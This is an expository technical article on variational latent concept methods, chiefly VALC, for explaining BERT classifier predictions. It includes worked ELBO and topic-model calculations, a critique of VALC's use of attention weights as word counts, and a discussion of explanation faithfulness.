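# Variational latent concepts as explanations of language model predictions

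## Language model predictions, latent concepts and variational inference

Variational latent concept methods are statistical techniques for explaining a language model's output, most often the label that a classifier assigns to a text. The analyst assumes that the vectors the model computes internally arose from a limited number of hidden groupings, and infers those groupings from the vectors. Each grouping is a hidden variable called a latent concept, such as "politics" or "praise for actors", and serves as a unit of explanation. The inference is "variational" because it replaces a quantity that is impractical to compute with the best available approximation. Wang, Tan and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to BERT and related models in *Variational Language Concepts for Interpreting Foundation Language Models*, calling their method VALC. Other researchers cluster the same kind of vectors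 or decompose them into learned directions.

### From a sentence to a label

A classifier might use BERT, the language model that Devlin, Chang and colleagues presented in *BERT* (2018), to label the one-line film review "A good cast will trump a weak plot" as positive or negative. BERT splits the text into tokens from a vocabulary of 30,000 words and word pieces and puts a special token, CLS (for "classification"), in front of them. The input vector for each token is the sum of three learned vectors, one for the token itself, one for its position and one for which sentence of a pair it belongs to. In the smaller of the two original versions, this vector has 768 numbers and passes through 12 layers.

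Every layer recomputes every token's vector by self-attention. For a given token, the layer assigns each position in the sentence a weight, with the weights adding up to one, and mixes information from the positions in those proportions. Twelve attention heads do this in parallel, each with its own weights. After the last layer, the vector for "trump" depends on "cast", "will" and "plot" as well as the word itself. This vector is the word's contextual embedding, and the same word has a different one in "Trump bought the tower". The CLS token draws on the whole sentence in the same way, and its final vector is the CLS embedding. VALC averages the CLS token's last-layer attention weights over the heads and uses them to measure how much each word counts.

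The remaining step is small. The classifier head is a matrix $W$ with one row of 768 numbers per label. Multiplying the CLS embedding $c$ by each row gives one score per label, and the softmax function (exponentiate each score, then divide by the total) turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p = \mathrm{softmax}(cW^{\top})$$

Scores of 2 for "positive" and 0 for "negative" would give probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12. With two labels, the head has 1,536 weights, while the pretrained network underneath, called the backbone, has 110 million.

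Fine-tuning, which trains the model on the labelled reviews, adjusts the backbone along with the head. Devlin and colleagues caution that the CLS vector is not a meaningful summary of a sentence before fine-tuning, so a concept found in a fine-tuned backbone may reflect the task as much as the language. The head takes only the CLS embedding as input, so the final-layer embedding of "trump" does not affect the label. The word affects the label through the earlier layers, whose vectors the last round of attention mixes into CLS. A method that groups final-layer word embeddings is therefore describing vectors that the head does not use, and it needs a further argument to connect the groups to the prediction.

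In a generative model such as GPT, each token attends only to the tokens on its left, and the model turns the final vector at each position into a probability for every possible next token. A user can put the review and a question into the prompt and take the label from the generated text, so the model needs no CLS token or separate head.

### Word scores and concepts

Most explanations of text classifiers assign each word a number. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) proposed LIME, which treats the classifier as a black box. LIME deletes random subsets of words from the text and records the classifier's output on each altered version. It then fits a linear model, limited to a few words, to these outputs, giving the most weight to the versions closest to the original. The model's coefficients are the explanation. In one of the paper's examples, a classifier separated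 newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy on held-out data, and LIME traced a prediction to the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re". "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, 99% of them in the atheism class, and a list of words is enough to expose a fault of this kind.

SHAP, introduced by Lundberg and Lee (2017) in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, uses the Shapley value from cooperative game theory. If we reveal the words of the review one at a time, each word changes the expected prediction by some amount. That amount depends on the order, so SHAP averages it over all possible orders. The averages add up exactly to the difference between the model's output on this text and its average output. Computing them requires estimating the model's output when some words are unknown, and a common shortcut treats the words as independent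 of one another, which is a strong assumption for language.

Integrated gradients works from the inside. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, start from a neutral baseline $x'$, which for text can be a set of all-zero embeddings, move in a straight line to the real input $x$, and accumulate the gradient of the output $F$ along the way:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

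These scores sum to $F(x) - F(x')$, and the method requires no change to the network.

Choosing a word score is partly a matter of choosing axioms. SHAP and integrated gradients are both justified by axioms, yet they can disagree. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$ with a baseline of zero and an input of $x_1 = 1$, $x_2 = 3$. Integrated gradients credits the whole output to $x_1$, while averaging over orders, as SHAP does, splits it evenly. They call a preference for either result "somewhat subjective". They also claimed that integrated gradients is the unique method of its kind, but later work produced counterexamples, as Lundstrom and Razaviyayn report in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023). That paper offers four other sets of axioms that do single out integrated gradients within a class of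 methods.

All such scores are assigned to a word in its position. In *Latent Concept-based Explanation of NLP Models*, Yu, Dalvi and colleagues (2024) illustrate the problem with the word "trump", which can be a verb, a family name or part of the name of a tower. A score of 0.4 on "trump" doesn't distinguish between these uses. A concept explanation would add which group of usages the contextual embedding falls into, such as verbs like "beat" and "outdo" or other surnames. Their method, LACOAT, does this by mapping the most important words to clusters of training representations. They present it as a hypothesis that the matching cluster is the facet of the word that the model used. An embedding can fall in a cluster of surnames even when the fact that the word is a surname has no effect on the predicted label.

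Concept methods still rely on word scores. LACOAT picks important words with integrated gradients, and VALC weights words by attention, so a defect in the scores also affects the concepts.

### Latent variables and the evidence lower bound

A latent variable is an unobserved quantity that a statistical model assumes has shaped the data. Here $z$ denotes the latent variables and $x$ the observations, which are the embeddings. The prior $p(z)$ is the probability of each value of $z$ before observing the data. The likelihood $p(x \mid z)$ is the probability of the data given $z$. The posterior $p(z \mid x)$ is the probability of each value of $z$ after observing the data, and a concept method uses it to infer which concept corresponds to a given embedding.

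In a Gaussian mixture, $z$ is the choice of a cluster. The model draws a cluster from the prior and then draws the observation from that cluster's Gaussian, a bell-shaped distribution with a centre and a spread. For real embeddings the centre is a vector of 768 numbers, but this example uses a single number and invented values. Verb uses of "trump" centre on 0, surname uses centre on 2, both clusters have a standard deviation of 1, and the two uses are equally common. For an occurrence with an embedding of 1.5, the verb cluster has density 0.130 and the surname cluster 0.352. Multiplying each density by the prior of one half gives 0.065 and 0.176. Their sum, 0.241, is the evidence $p(x)$, the total probability of the observation under the model. Dividing each product by the evidence gives the posterior, which is 0.269 for the verb and 0.731 for the surname.

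With known clusters and one word, this calculation takes a minute by hand. Blei, Kucukelbir and McAuliffe (2016), in *Variational Inference*, show that when the cluster centres are also unknown, the evidence becomes a sum over every way of assigning $n$ observations to $K$ clusters. This sum has $K^n$ terms, or $10^{50}$ for ten clusters and fifty words.

Variational inference avoids the sum by choosing a simpler family of distributions $q(z)$ and searching it for the member closest to the posterior. The measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average under $q$ of $\log q(z) - \log p(z \mid x)$. It is never negative, it is zero when the two distributions coincide, and it changes if one swaps them. Computing it directly would require the posterior, which is the unknown. But since $p(z \mid x) = p(z, x)/p(x)$, one can expand it:

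$$\mathrm{KL}(q(z)\,\|\,p(z \mid x)) = \mathbb{E}_q[\log q(z)] - \mathbb{E}_q[\log p(z, x)] + \log p(x)$$

Rearranging gives

$$\log p(x) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_q[\log p(z, x)] - \mathbb{E}_q[\log q(z)]}_{\mathrm{ELBO}(q)} + \mathrm{KL}(q(z)\,\|\,p(z \mid x))$$

The bracketed part is the evidence lower bound, or ELBO, and we can compute all of it. The ELBO never exceeds $\log p(x)$ because the KL term is never negative. Since $\log p(x)$ does not depend on $q$, any change to $q$ that raises the ELBO reduces the KL divergence between $q$ and the posterior by the same amount. In the "trump" example, $\log p(x)$ is −1.424, and four candidates for $q$ compare as follows.

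| $q$(verb) | $q$(surname) | ELBO | Gap to $\log p(x)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | −1.544 | 0.120 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | −1.512 | 0.088 |
| 0 | 1 | −1.737 | 0.313 |
| 0.269 | 0.731 | −1.424 | 0 |

The bound equals the log evidence only at the true posterior, so the choice of family limits the answer however good the optimiser is. If the family contained only all-or-nothing assignments, the search would stop at −1.737 and assign all the probability to the surname, even though the posterior gives the verb a probability of more than one in four.

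The ELBO also equals $\mathbb{E}_q[\log p(x \mid z)] - \mathrm{KL}(q(z)\,\|\,p(z))$. The first term is higher when the concepts account for the data better, and the second is a penalty that grows as $q(z)$ moves away from the prior, so the search has to balance the two. Variational sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite an activation in terms of a few learned directions, use a similar KL penalty.

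Variational inference is used mainly for its speed. The chief alternative, Markov chain Monte Carlo, draws samples that converge on the exact posterior but usually takes far more computation. Blei and colleagues note that variational inference has no such guarantee and generally underestimates the variance of the posterior. A method built on it therefore tends to understate the uncertainty in its latent variables. They add that choosing a model by its ELBO, as one might when deciding how many concepts to allow, sometimes works in practice but has no theoretical justification.

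### What a representation encodes and what the model uses

The ELBO above does not include the classifier's label. If a mixture fits the embeddings well and finds a clear surname cluster, this shows that the embeddings encode the distinction between surnames and verbs, but not that the classifier uses it.

Researchers learned from probing to distinguish the information a model's representations contain from the information the model uses. Probing means training a small classifier, the probe, to predict some property from those representations. Researchers once took an accurate probe as good evidence that the model used the property. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) compared models whose training task required a property, such as the tense of a verb or the number of its subject, with models whose task did not. The probes did about equally well on both. This was also true when the word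 embeddings were trained from scratch, which makes it hard to attribute the result to information left over from pretraining.

A more direct test is to remove the property and measure how the model's behaviour changes. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) did this by erasing a property from the representation, and found that high probing accuracy did not mean the model relied on the property for its main task. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) compared INLP, an older erasure technique, with two newer and more precise ones, mean projection and LEACE. In two of three cases, deleting random directions hurt the main task more than deleting the property with INLP did. This never happened with mean projection or LEACE, and models treated with them also recovered better when the experimenters restored the missing information. So a fall in performance after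 an erasure is evidence of use only if a random erasure does less damage. The same control applies to concept editing, which adds or subtracts a concept's vector and measures the change in the prediction.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects the reasoning process that led to the model's prediction, from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people. A text generator trained on explanations written by humans will produce plausible explanations, but they may not be faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case when, for instance, a judge relies on the explanation of a recidivism forecast.

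On their view, asking people to rate explanations therefore cannot test faithfulness, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. Measuring whether explanations help people do a task better does not test it either. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and would make better decisions, even though every highlight misdescribed the model. These objections are serious for latent concepts, whose appeal is that a labelled group of words reads more naturally than a row of scores.

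How to measure faithfulness instead is less settled. Jacovi and Goldberg find that existing tests rely on one or another of three assumptions, none of them secure. The first is that the parts of an input contribute independently to the prediction, which would justify tests that delete the supposedly important words. The second is that a model reasons similarly on similar inputs that receive similar outputs, so its explanations for them should also be similar. The third, which causes the most difficulty for concept methods, is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. Under this assumption, a method is unfaithful if it explains equivalent models differently, which a method that reads internal vectors could easily do. Yu and colleagues ran two fine-tuned models on the same input, and both predicted the correct label. One model's concept was a large,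 mixed group with many words from finance and economics, while the other's was a small group made up mostly of units of measurement. Agreement on one input is far from equivalence, so the models may have reasoned differently. But the label alone is not enough to tell whether they did or whether an explanation was faulty.

Any explanation simpler than the model loses something, so Jacovi and Goldberg expect people to find a counterexample to every method. They recommend asking how faithful a method is, and for which models, tasks and inputs, rather than whether it is faithful. This graded standard seems the only workable one for latent concepts, which are summaries by design.

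### Explaining a finished model or building a different one

LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients are post-hoc methods, which explain a trained model without changing its weights. VALC and LACOAT are also post-hoc, as are sparse autoencoders in their usual role, where they are trained on the activations of a frozen model. Concept bottleneck models instead compute a set of concept activations and classify from those alone. Wang and colleagues set aside these models, along with networks redesigned for interpretability, because they often need extra supervision or retraining and so cannot explain an existing classifier.

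Redesigning a model to explain its predictions does not guarantee that the explanations are faithful. According to Jacovi and Goldberg, the claim that a model is "inherently interpretable" must pass the same tests as a post-hoc explanation. Their cautionary example is attention. Researchers had treated attention weights as a built-in explanation of what a network relied on, until several studies in 2019 cast doubt on this. The same doubt applies to VALC, because its word weights are attention weights.

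## How VALC infers concepts from embeddings and attention

VALC is a topic model that uses a language model's internal vectors as its data. Topic models describe collections of documents statistically. VALC takes most of its method from one published in 2003 and adds contextual embeddings and word counts computed from attention.

### Ancestors in topic modelling

*Latent Dirichlet Allocation* (Blei, Ng and Jordan, 2003) proposed LDA, a model in which a topic is a probability distribution over a vocabulary. A topic about schools, for example, gives high probability to "students" and "teachers". Each document has its own proportions of topics, and each of its words comes from one topic, drawn in those proportions. LDA ignores word order. When fitted with 100 topics to 16,000 newswire articles, it split the name "William Randolph Hearst Foundation" between several topics. Blei, Ng and Jordan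 claim in a footnote only that their topics are useful for representing distributions over words, but a concept offered as the reason for a prediction needs a stronger claim.

LDA treats words as entries in a list, so "teacher" is no closer to "instructor" than to "ozone". Das, Zaheer and Dyer (2015), in *Gaussian LDA for Topic Models with Word Embeddings*, replaced each word with a vector from word2vec and made each topic a Gaussian over those vectors. Word2vec places words with similar uses near one another. Their model produced a topic of human names, which LDA did not, but lacked LDA's topic on space. They measured much higher topic coherence for their model than for LDA, but concede that the comparison favours their model because the vectors and the coherence statistics both came from Wikipedia.

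VALC's generative process is nearly the same as Gaussian LDA's. Its use of variational inference also has a precedent. Das and colleagues fitted Gaussian LDA with Gibbs sampling, a Markov chain Monte Carlo method, but they credit a 2012 paper on audio retrieval with fitting the same model by variational inference. Gaussian LDA did not account for context because it used word2vec, which gives a word one vector for all its uses.

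Contextual embeddings remove this limit. *Topic Modeling with Contextualized Word Representation Clusters* (2020) clustered the vectors of individual word occurrences and obtained topics at least as good as LDA's. Other researchers clustered whole documents. Grootendorst (2022), in *BERTopic*, computes one embedding per document, compresses the embeddings to fewer dimensions, and groups them with an algorithm that can leave outliers ungrouped. BERTopic then picks words to describe each group by the score

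$$W_{t,c} = \mathrm{tf}_{t,c}\cdot\log\left(1+\frac{A}{\mathrm{tf}_t}\right)$$

where $\mathrm{tf}_{t,c}$ is the frequency of word $t$ in group $c$, $\mathrm{tf}_t$ is its frequency in all groups together, and $A$ is the average number of words per group. A word scores highly if it is common in the group and rare elsewhere. CETopic, the method of Zhang, Fang and colleagues (2022), in *Is Neural Topic Modelling Better than Clustering?*, also clusters text embeddings and then selects words. It produced more coherent and more varied topics than neural topic models did. Coherence and variety are properties of the word lists, though, and Grootendorst calls such measures proxies for a subjective judgement.

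Wang and colleagues object that these pipelines compress and cluster embeddings in separate steps, so the clusters may lose information from the embeddings. They also object that one topic per document gives no information about individual words, though this does not apply to the 2020 clusters of word occurrences. None of these methods used information about which words contributed to the CLS embedding, and VALC gets that information from attention.

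### The generative process

VALC models a corpus as having $K$ concepts, which all documents share. Wang and colleagues set $K$ to 100 in their quantitative experiments. Concept $k$ is a Gaussian with centre $\mu_k$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma_k$, which describes how far and in which directions embeddings spread around the centre.

1. Draw the document's concept proportions $\theta$ from a Dirichlet distribution with parameter $\alpha$.
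2. For each word $j$, draw a concept index $z_j$ in the proportions $\theta$, then draw the word's embedding $e_j$ from the Gaussian of that concept.

A Dirichlet distribution generates proportions, which are non-negative numbers that add up to one. With two concepts and $\alpha = (1, 1)$, every split between them is equally likely in advance. Larger values of $\alpha$ make even splits more likely, and values below one make it more likely that a single concept dominates a document.

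The process is a simplification that lets us infer $z$ and $\theta$ from the embeddings, not a description of how BERT computes them. For example, it draws the embeddings in a document independently once the concepts are fixed. In BERT, self-attention makes them far from independent, so VALC will tend to be more confident about a document's concepts than the data warrant.

### Attention weights as word counts

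LDA counts a word twice if it occurs twice. VALC gives word $j$ a virtual count $w_j$, which can be fractional. It raises the word's Gaussian density to the power $w_j$, so a word with a count of 2 has the same effect on the likelihood as two identical embeddings from the same concept. Wang and colleagues propose three ways to set the counts from $a_j$, the CLS token's attention to word $j$ in the last layer. The table applies them to an invented text of three words with attention weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

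| Scheme | Count $w_j$ | Counts for the three words |
|---|---|---|
| Identical weights | $1$ | 1, 1, 1 |
| Attention, fixed length | $J' a_j$, with the same $J'$ for every document | 6, 3, 1 (if $J' = 10$) |
| Attention, variable length | $J a_j / \sum_i a_i$, where $J$ is the document's true length | 1.8, 0.9, 0.3 |

The division in the last scheme is necessary because padding tokens, which bring short texts up to a standard length, can take some of the attention. The choice between the two attention schemes also changes how much evidence a document supplies. With a fixed length, a six-word text counts for about as much as a 120-word text (roughly the average lengths in two of the datasets Wang and colleagues used). With a variable length, a text's counts add up to its number of words.

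The paper's main argument for using attention concerns stop words, such as "the" and "a". It reports that BERT's attention to these words tends to be much lower, so VALC can largely ignore them, whereas ordinary topic models need someone to delete them first. The paper also proves a theorem about attention schemes that give every content word at least the average weight and every stop word at most the average. Concepts fitted with such a scheme assign the content words a likelihood at least as high as concepts fitted with equal weights do.

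The theorem applies to fewer cases than it seems to, because it also limits how high a content word's weight can go. If a corpus has equal numbers of content words and stop words, each content word's weight must be between one and two times the average. Real attention weights may fall outside such limits. In a corpus without stop words, the upper and lower limits are the same, so the theorem allows only equal weights.

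The experiments may have used such corpora. Wang and colleagues followed earlier topic-modelling work in preparing their data, and their versions of 20 Newsgroups and BBC News contain 16,309 and 2,225 documents. Grootendorst used versions with the same document counts, with stop words and punctuation removed and every word reduced to its dictionary form. If VALC used the same copies, as seems likely, those two datasets did not test how it handles stop words. BERT would also have received lists of dictionary forms instead of normal sentences, for which contextual embeddings are more useful.

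### Inferring the concepts of one document

Suppose we already know the centres and covariances. Inference then means finding the posterior over the document's proportions $\theta$ and the concept index of every word. The unknown $\theta$ ties the words together, since evidence that one word belongs to a concept makes the concept more likely for the others. Exact calculation is therefore impractical. Like LDA, VALC approximates the posterior with a family that cuts this tie:

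$$q(\theta, z) = q(\theta \mid \gamma)\prod_j q(z_j \mid \phi_j)$$

Here $q(\theta \mid \gamma)$ is a Dirichlet distribution with one parameter $\gamma_k$ per concept, and $\phi_{jk}$ is the probability that word $j$ belongs to concept $k$. The expected share of concept $k$ in the document is $\gamma_k$ divided by the sum of all the $\gamma$ values. So $\gamma$ gives the document-level explanation, and $\phi$ gives the word-level one.

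VALC alternates between two updates. The first is

$$\phi_{jk} \propto \frac{w_j}{|\Sigma_k|^{1/2}}\exp\left[\Psi(\gamma_k) - \Psi\Big(\sum_i \gamma_i\Big) - \tfrac{1}{2}(e_j-\mu_k)^{\top}\Sigma_k^{-1}(e_j-\mu_k)\right]$$

followed by division so that each word's probabilities add up to one. The last term in the exponent lowers the probability of a concept whose centre is far from the embedding, with distance measured relative to the concept's spread. The function $\Psi$, called digamma, is the derivative of the logarithm of the gamma function, and the difference of the two $\Psi$ terms equals the expected logarithm of $\theta_k$. It raises the probability of concepts that are already prominent in the document. The update is close to Bayes' rule, with the document's current proportions as the prior and the Gaussian density as the likelihood.

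The count $w_j$ appears at the front but has no effect. It is the same for every concept, so it cancels when the probabilities are made to add up to one. Attention enters through the second update:

$$\gamma_k = \alpha_k + \sum_j \phi_{jk}w_j$$

VALC splits each word's virtual count among the concepts in the proportions $\phi_j$ and adds each share to the document's total for that concept. LDA's updates have the same form, but they use the topic's probability for the word instead of the Gaussian density, and every count equals one.

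### One sweep by hand

An example with one-dimensional embeddings shows how much depends on the counts. Suppose two concepts have centres at 0 and 4, each with a variance of 1. The document's three words have embeddings of 0.5, 3.5 and 2.2, and the variable-length scheme above gives them counts of 1.8, 0.9 and 0.3. With $\alpha = (1, 1)$ and equal starting values of $\gamma$, the $\Psi$ terms cancel and only the distances matter.

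For the word at 2.2, the squared distances to the centres are 4.84 and 3.24. Half the difference is 0.8, so the odds in favour of the second concept are $e^{0.8}$, or about 2.2 to 1, which gives that concept a probability of 0.69. Each of the other two words is close to one centre.

| Embedding | Count | $\phi$ for concept 1 | $\phi$ for concept 2 | Added to $\gamma_1$ | Added to $\gamma_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
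| 0.5 | 1.8 | 0.998 | 0.002 | 1.796 | 0.004 |
| 3.5 | 0.9 | 0.002 | 0.998 | 0.002 | 0.898 |
| 2.2 | 0.3 | 0.310 | 0.690 | 0.093 | 0.207 |

Adding the columns to $\alpha$ gives $\gamma \approx (2.89, 2.11)$, so the first concept has the larger expected share, at 58%. If all three words count equally, the same $\phi$ values give $\gamma \approx (2.31, 2.69)$, and the second concept has the larger share, at 54%. Repeating the updates until they converge widens both gaps slightly, to (2.92, 2.08) with attention and (2.26, 2.74) without. The embeddings and concepts are the same in both calculations, so the difference in which concept the method would report as the document's main one is due to the attention weights alone.

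Wang and colleagues point out that the second update also works for a phrase if we sum over only its words. The phrase containing the second and third words would have $\gamma \approx (1.10, 2.10)$ after the first sweep, so its leading concept differs from the document's.

Divided words like the one at 2.2 are probably rarer with real embeddings. Suppose two concepts have unit variances and centres only 0.2 apart in each of 768 dimensions. The squared distance between the centres is about 31, so an embedding at one centre is more than four million times as likely under that concept as under the other. Most of VALC's fractional assignments may therefore be close to zero or one, which would weaken the advantage Wang and colleagues claim for them over methods that give each word to a single concept.

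### Learning the concepts from the corpus

In practice the centres and covariances are unknown too. VALC starts from initial values, runs the updates for $\phi$ and $\gamma$, re-estimates the concepts, and repeats. The new centre of a concept is a weighted average of all the embeddings in the corpus:

$$\mu_k = \frac{\sum_{m,j}\phi_{mjk}w_{mj}e_{mj}}{\sum_{m,j}\phi_{mjk}w_{mj}}$$

The index $m$ runs over documents. The covariance is the same kind of average, taken over the products $(e_{mj}-\mu_k)(e_{mj}-\mu_k)^{\top}$. The centres therefore move towards words with high attention. If the three words above were the whole corpus, the centres would move from 0 and 4 to 0.59 and 3.25. With equal counts they would move to 0.91 and 2.96, because the word at 2.2, between the two groups, would have more weight in both averages.

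This step can go wrong when a concept has little data. In the example with attention, the first concept's variance falls from 1 to 0.15 in a single step, because one word supplies nearly all of its count. A concept that closes in on a single embedding has a variance near zero and a density that grows without limit. To prevent this, Wang and colleagues put a Normal-Inverse-Wishart prior on each concept, as Das and colleagues had done. This is a joint distribution over a centre and a covariance matrix that makes the averages easy to compute. Writing $\tilde{\mu}_k$ for the weighted average above and $n_k$ for its denominator, which is the concept's total virtual count, the smoothed centre is

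$$\mu_k \leftarrow \frac{\kappa_0\mu_0 + n_k\tilde{\mu}_k}{\kappa_0+n_k}$$

The prior acts like $\kappa_0$ extra words placed at $\mu_0$. With $\kappa_0 = 1$ and $\mu_0 = 2$, the first centre in the example would move to 1.08 instead of 0.59, whereas a concept with thousands of words would barely notice the prior. The smoothed covariance is

$$\Sigma_k \leftarrow \frac{\Lambda_0 + S_k + \frac{\kappa_0 n_k}{\kappa_0+n_k}(\tilde{\mu}_k-\mu_0)(\tilde{\mu}_k-\mu_0)^{\top}}{\nu_0+n_k-K-1}$$

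where $S_k$ is the weighted sum of squared deviations from $\tilde{\mu}_k$, and $\Lambda_0$ and $\nu_0$ set the size and strength of the prior. The $K$ in the denominator looks like a slip. The mean of an inverse-Wishart distribution has the dimension of the embedding, $d$, in that position. With 100 concepts and 768 dimensions the difference is substantial for a concept with few words.

Going through a whole corpus before every update is slow, so Wang and colleagues work with minibatches, small groups of documents. For a minibatch of $B$ documents they compute the smoothed centre from that batch alone, $\bar{\mu}_k$, and blend it with the current one:

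$$\mu_k \leftarrow \frac{\rho N\mu_k + (1-\rho)B\bar{\mu}_k}{\rho N+(1-\rho)B}$$

$N$ is a running count that tends towards $B$, and $\rho$ lies between zero and one. Once $N$ equals $B$, a $\rho$ of 0.99 moves the centre 1% of the way to the batch's value. The covariance follows the same rule. As printed, the blend depends on the number of documents in the batch, regardless of how many of their words belong to the concept. If a batch contains almost no words of concept $k$, the smoothed centre for that batch is close to $\mu_0$, and the update moves the concept slightly towards the prior. This could happen often with 100 concepts and short texts, and counting words separately for each concept would avoid it.

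Wang and colleagues give the computational complexity as $O(TKd^2)$, where $T$ is the number of passes through the data, and say that about three passes are enough. The formula has no term for the size of the corpus. Comparing a single embedding with $K$ Gaussians already takes about $Kd^2$ operations, and Das and colleagues give the same complexity per embedding for an optimised version of their sampler, so the formula must be per word. For the roughly 780,000 words of the 20 Newsgroups data, three passes take about $1.4 \times 10^{14}$ operations. This is manageable, and training took less than a few hours per dataset on one graphics card.

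### The updates and the printed bound do not match

Wang and colleagues present the updates as the result of maximising the ELBO. Differentiating the ELBO they print leads to different ones. Write $E_k$ for $\Psi(\gamma_k)-\Psi(\sum_i\gamma_i)$ and $\mathcal{N}_{jk}$ for the density of embedding $j$ under concept $k$. In the printed ELBO, the terms that involve word $j$'s assignment are

$$\sum_k \phi_{jk}\left[E_k + w_j\log\mathcal{N}_{jk} - \log\phi_{jk}\right]$$

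The count multiplies the log density alone. Setting the derivative with respect to $\phi_{jk}$ to zero, while keeping the probabilities' sum at one, gives

$$\phi_{jk}\propto e^{\Psi(\gamma_k)}\,\mathcal{N}_{jk}^{\,w_j}$$

so the count should appear as an exponent, where it would not cancel. For $\gamma$, collect everything that multiplies $E_k$, including the terms from the Dirichlet prior and from $q(\theta)$. The total is $\alpha_k + \sum_j\phi_{jk} - \gamma_k$, and the derivatives with respect to $\gamma$ vanish when this is zero for every concept. Hence $\gamma_k = \alpha_k+\sum_j\phi_{jk}$, without any counts.

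The printed updates do follow from a different objective, in which the count multiplies all of a word's terms:

$$w_j\sum_k \phi_{jk}\left[E_k + \log\mathcal{N}_{jk} - \log\phi_{jk}\right]$$

Now $w_j$ is a common factor and drops out of the equation for $\phi$, while every $\phi_{jk}$ in the equation for $\gamma$ is multiplied by $w_j$. For whole-number counts, the two objectives correspond to different models. If a word has a count of 2, the model under the printed ELBO draws one concept for the word and observes its embedding twice, whereas the alternative draws a concept separately for each of the two occurrences, as in LDA. The alternative is a sensible model, and its objective is also a lower bound on a log-likelihood, but one in which the count weights each word's whole mixture density.

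In the example, the updates derived from the printed ELBO give $\gamma\approx(2.44, 2.56)$ after one sweep and (2.43, 2.57) when they settle, so the second concept leads even though the first word has 60% of the attention. Under these updates, each word adds exactly one to the total of $\gamma$, and attention can influence the document's concepts only by making the assignments of low-attention words more even. That influence would nearly vanish if most assignments in 768 dimensions are close to zero or one. The update for the centres is the same under both objectives, so attention shapes the corpus-wide concepts in either case. But its strong effect on a document's leading concept depends on updates that do not follow from the printed ELBO. Wang and colleagues state their theorem about mutual information for the printed ELBO, so it does not automatically cover the objective that those updates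 maximise.

### Is attention evidence of importance?

Attention decides the result of the hand calculation, so the explanation can be no better than attention is at measuring how much each word mattered. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested this on a range of language tasks. They found that learned attention weights often did not correlate with gradient-based measures of importance, and that very different attention distributions could produce equivalent predictions. If the same is true of BERT, VALC could give different leading concepts for the same text and prediction, depending on which of several equally good attention patterns the model learned.

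Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that the verdict depends on what one means by an explanation, and that a fair test has to take the rest of the model into account. They proposed four tests:

- replace the learned weights with uniform ones and see whether performance suffers;
- train the model with several random seeds to measure how much attention varies by chance;
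- freeze the attention weights from a trained model and use them in a separate diagnostic model;
- train a complete model to produce misleading attention while keeping its predictions.

Misleading distributions existed but performed poorly in the diagnostic model, which suggests that the learned weights carry information that the substitutes lack. Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that the earlier work had not disproved that attention is useful for explanation. This conclusion is weaker than the one VALC requires, which is that attention weights measure importance.

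*The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) asks why anyone who wants faithful importance scores for input words should prefer attention to saliency methods, such as integrated gradients, which are designed to produce such scores. The question applies to VALC because its updates could use any non-negative word score in place of attention weights. Wang and colleagues suggest using identical weights for networks without attention.

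In *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, Akula and Zhu (2022) studied only tasks where attention correlates well with feature importance, and tested whether showing attention to people increased their trust in the model and their reliance on it. They concluded from extensive experiments that attention cannot serve as an explanation. Their result concerns usefulness to people, so it has little bearing on whether VALC's counts are faithful. *Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023), a survey, judged the dispute "unlikely to be resolved soon". It also noted that changing attention weights without retraining the model can bias an evaluation, a criticism that applies to some of the evidence against attention.

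Wiegreffe and Pinter's experiments used recurrent networks, which read a text word by word, often with a single attention layer near the output. BERT adds other difficulties. The vectors in its later layers already mix in information from other words, so attention to a position is not the same as attention to the word there. The attention weight also multiplies another vector computed from that position, so a high weight contributes little if this vector is small. Averaging over 12 heads, as VALC does, hides cases in which only one head matters to the label.

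Another problem is that, in their main comparison, Wang and colleagues kept the pretrained BERT backbone fixed and trained only a classifier on top of it. The attention weights, and therefore the counts, would have been the same for any other set of labels. The counts can show what the CLS embedding drew on, but not which parts of that embedding the classifier used to tell one newsgroup from another.

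The most direct check within VALC would be to run the method with identical counts and with attention-based counts and compare the explanations, much like the uniform-weights test. Wang and colleagues support the use of attention with the theorem about stop words, but their results tables do not compare the counting schemes. The "weighted" and "unweighted" variants in their editing experiments differ in how strongly they subtract a concept, not in how they set the counts.

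### Two documents from M10

M10 is a collection of 8,355 texts, averaging about six words each, in ten subject classes that include biology, agriculture and computer science. Wang and colleagues trained VALC on it and examined several documents, including one about machine learning that BERT correctly assigns to computer science. At the document level, VALC associates this text with a concept they call data analysis, whose nearest words include "sampling" and "similarity". At the word level, it places "kernel" in the same concept. Wang and colleagues interpret this to mean that BERT chose computer science because the text involves data analysis, and that "kernel" is the word responsible.

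BERT labels another document as agriculture when its correct label is petroleum chemistry. Wang and colleagues attribute the error to the word "air", which VALC places in a concept they call farming. The words nearest the concept's centre include "summer" and "heating". A developer would want this kind of explanation because it connects a mistake to one word and gives a reason. But VALC does not use BERT's label, so people who could see both the concept and the error made the link between "air" and agriculture. Deleting "air" and running BERT again would show whether the label depends on it, but Wang and colleagues do not report doing so for this document.

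## What the mutual-information guarantee covers, and models that include the prediction

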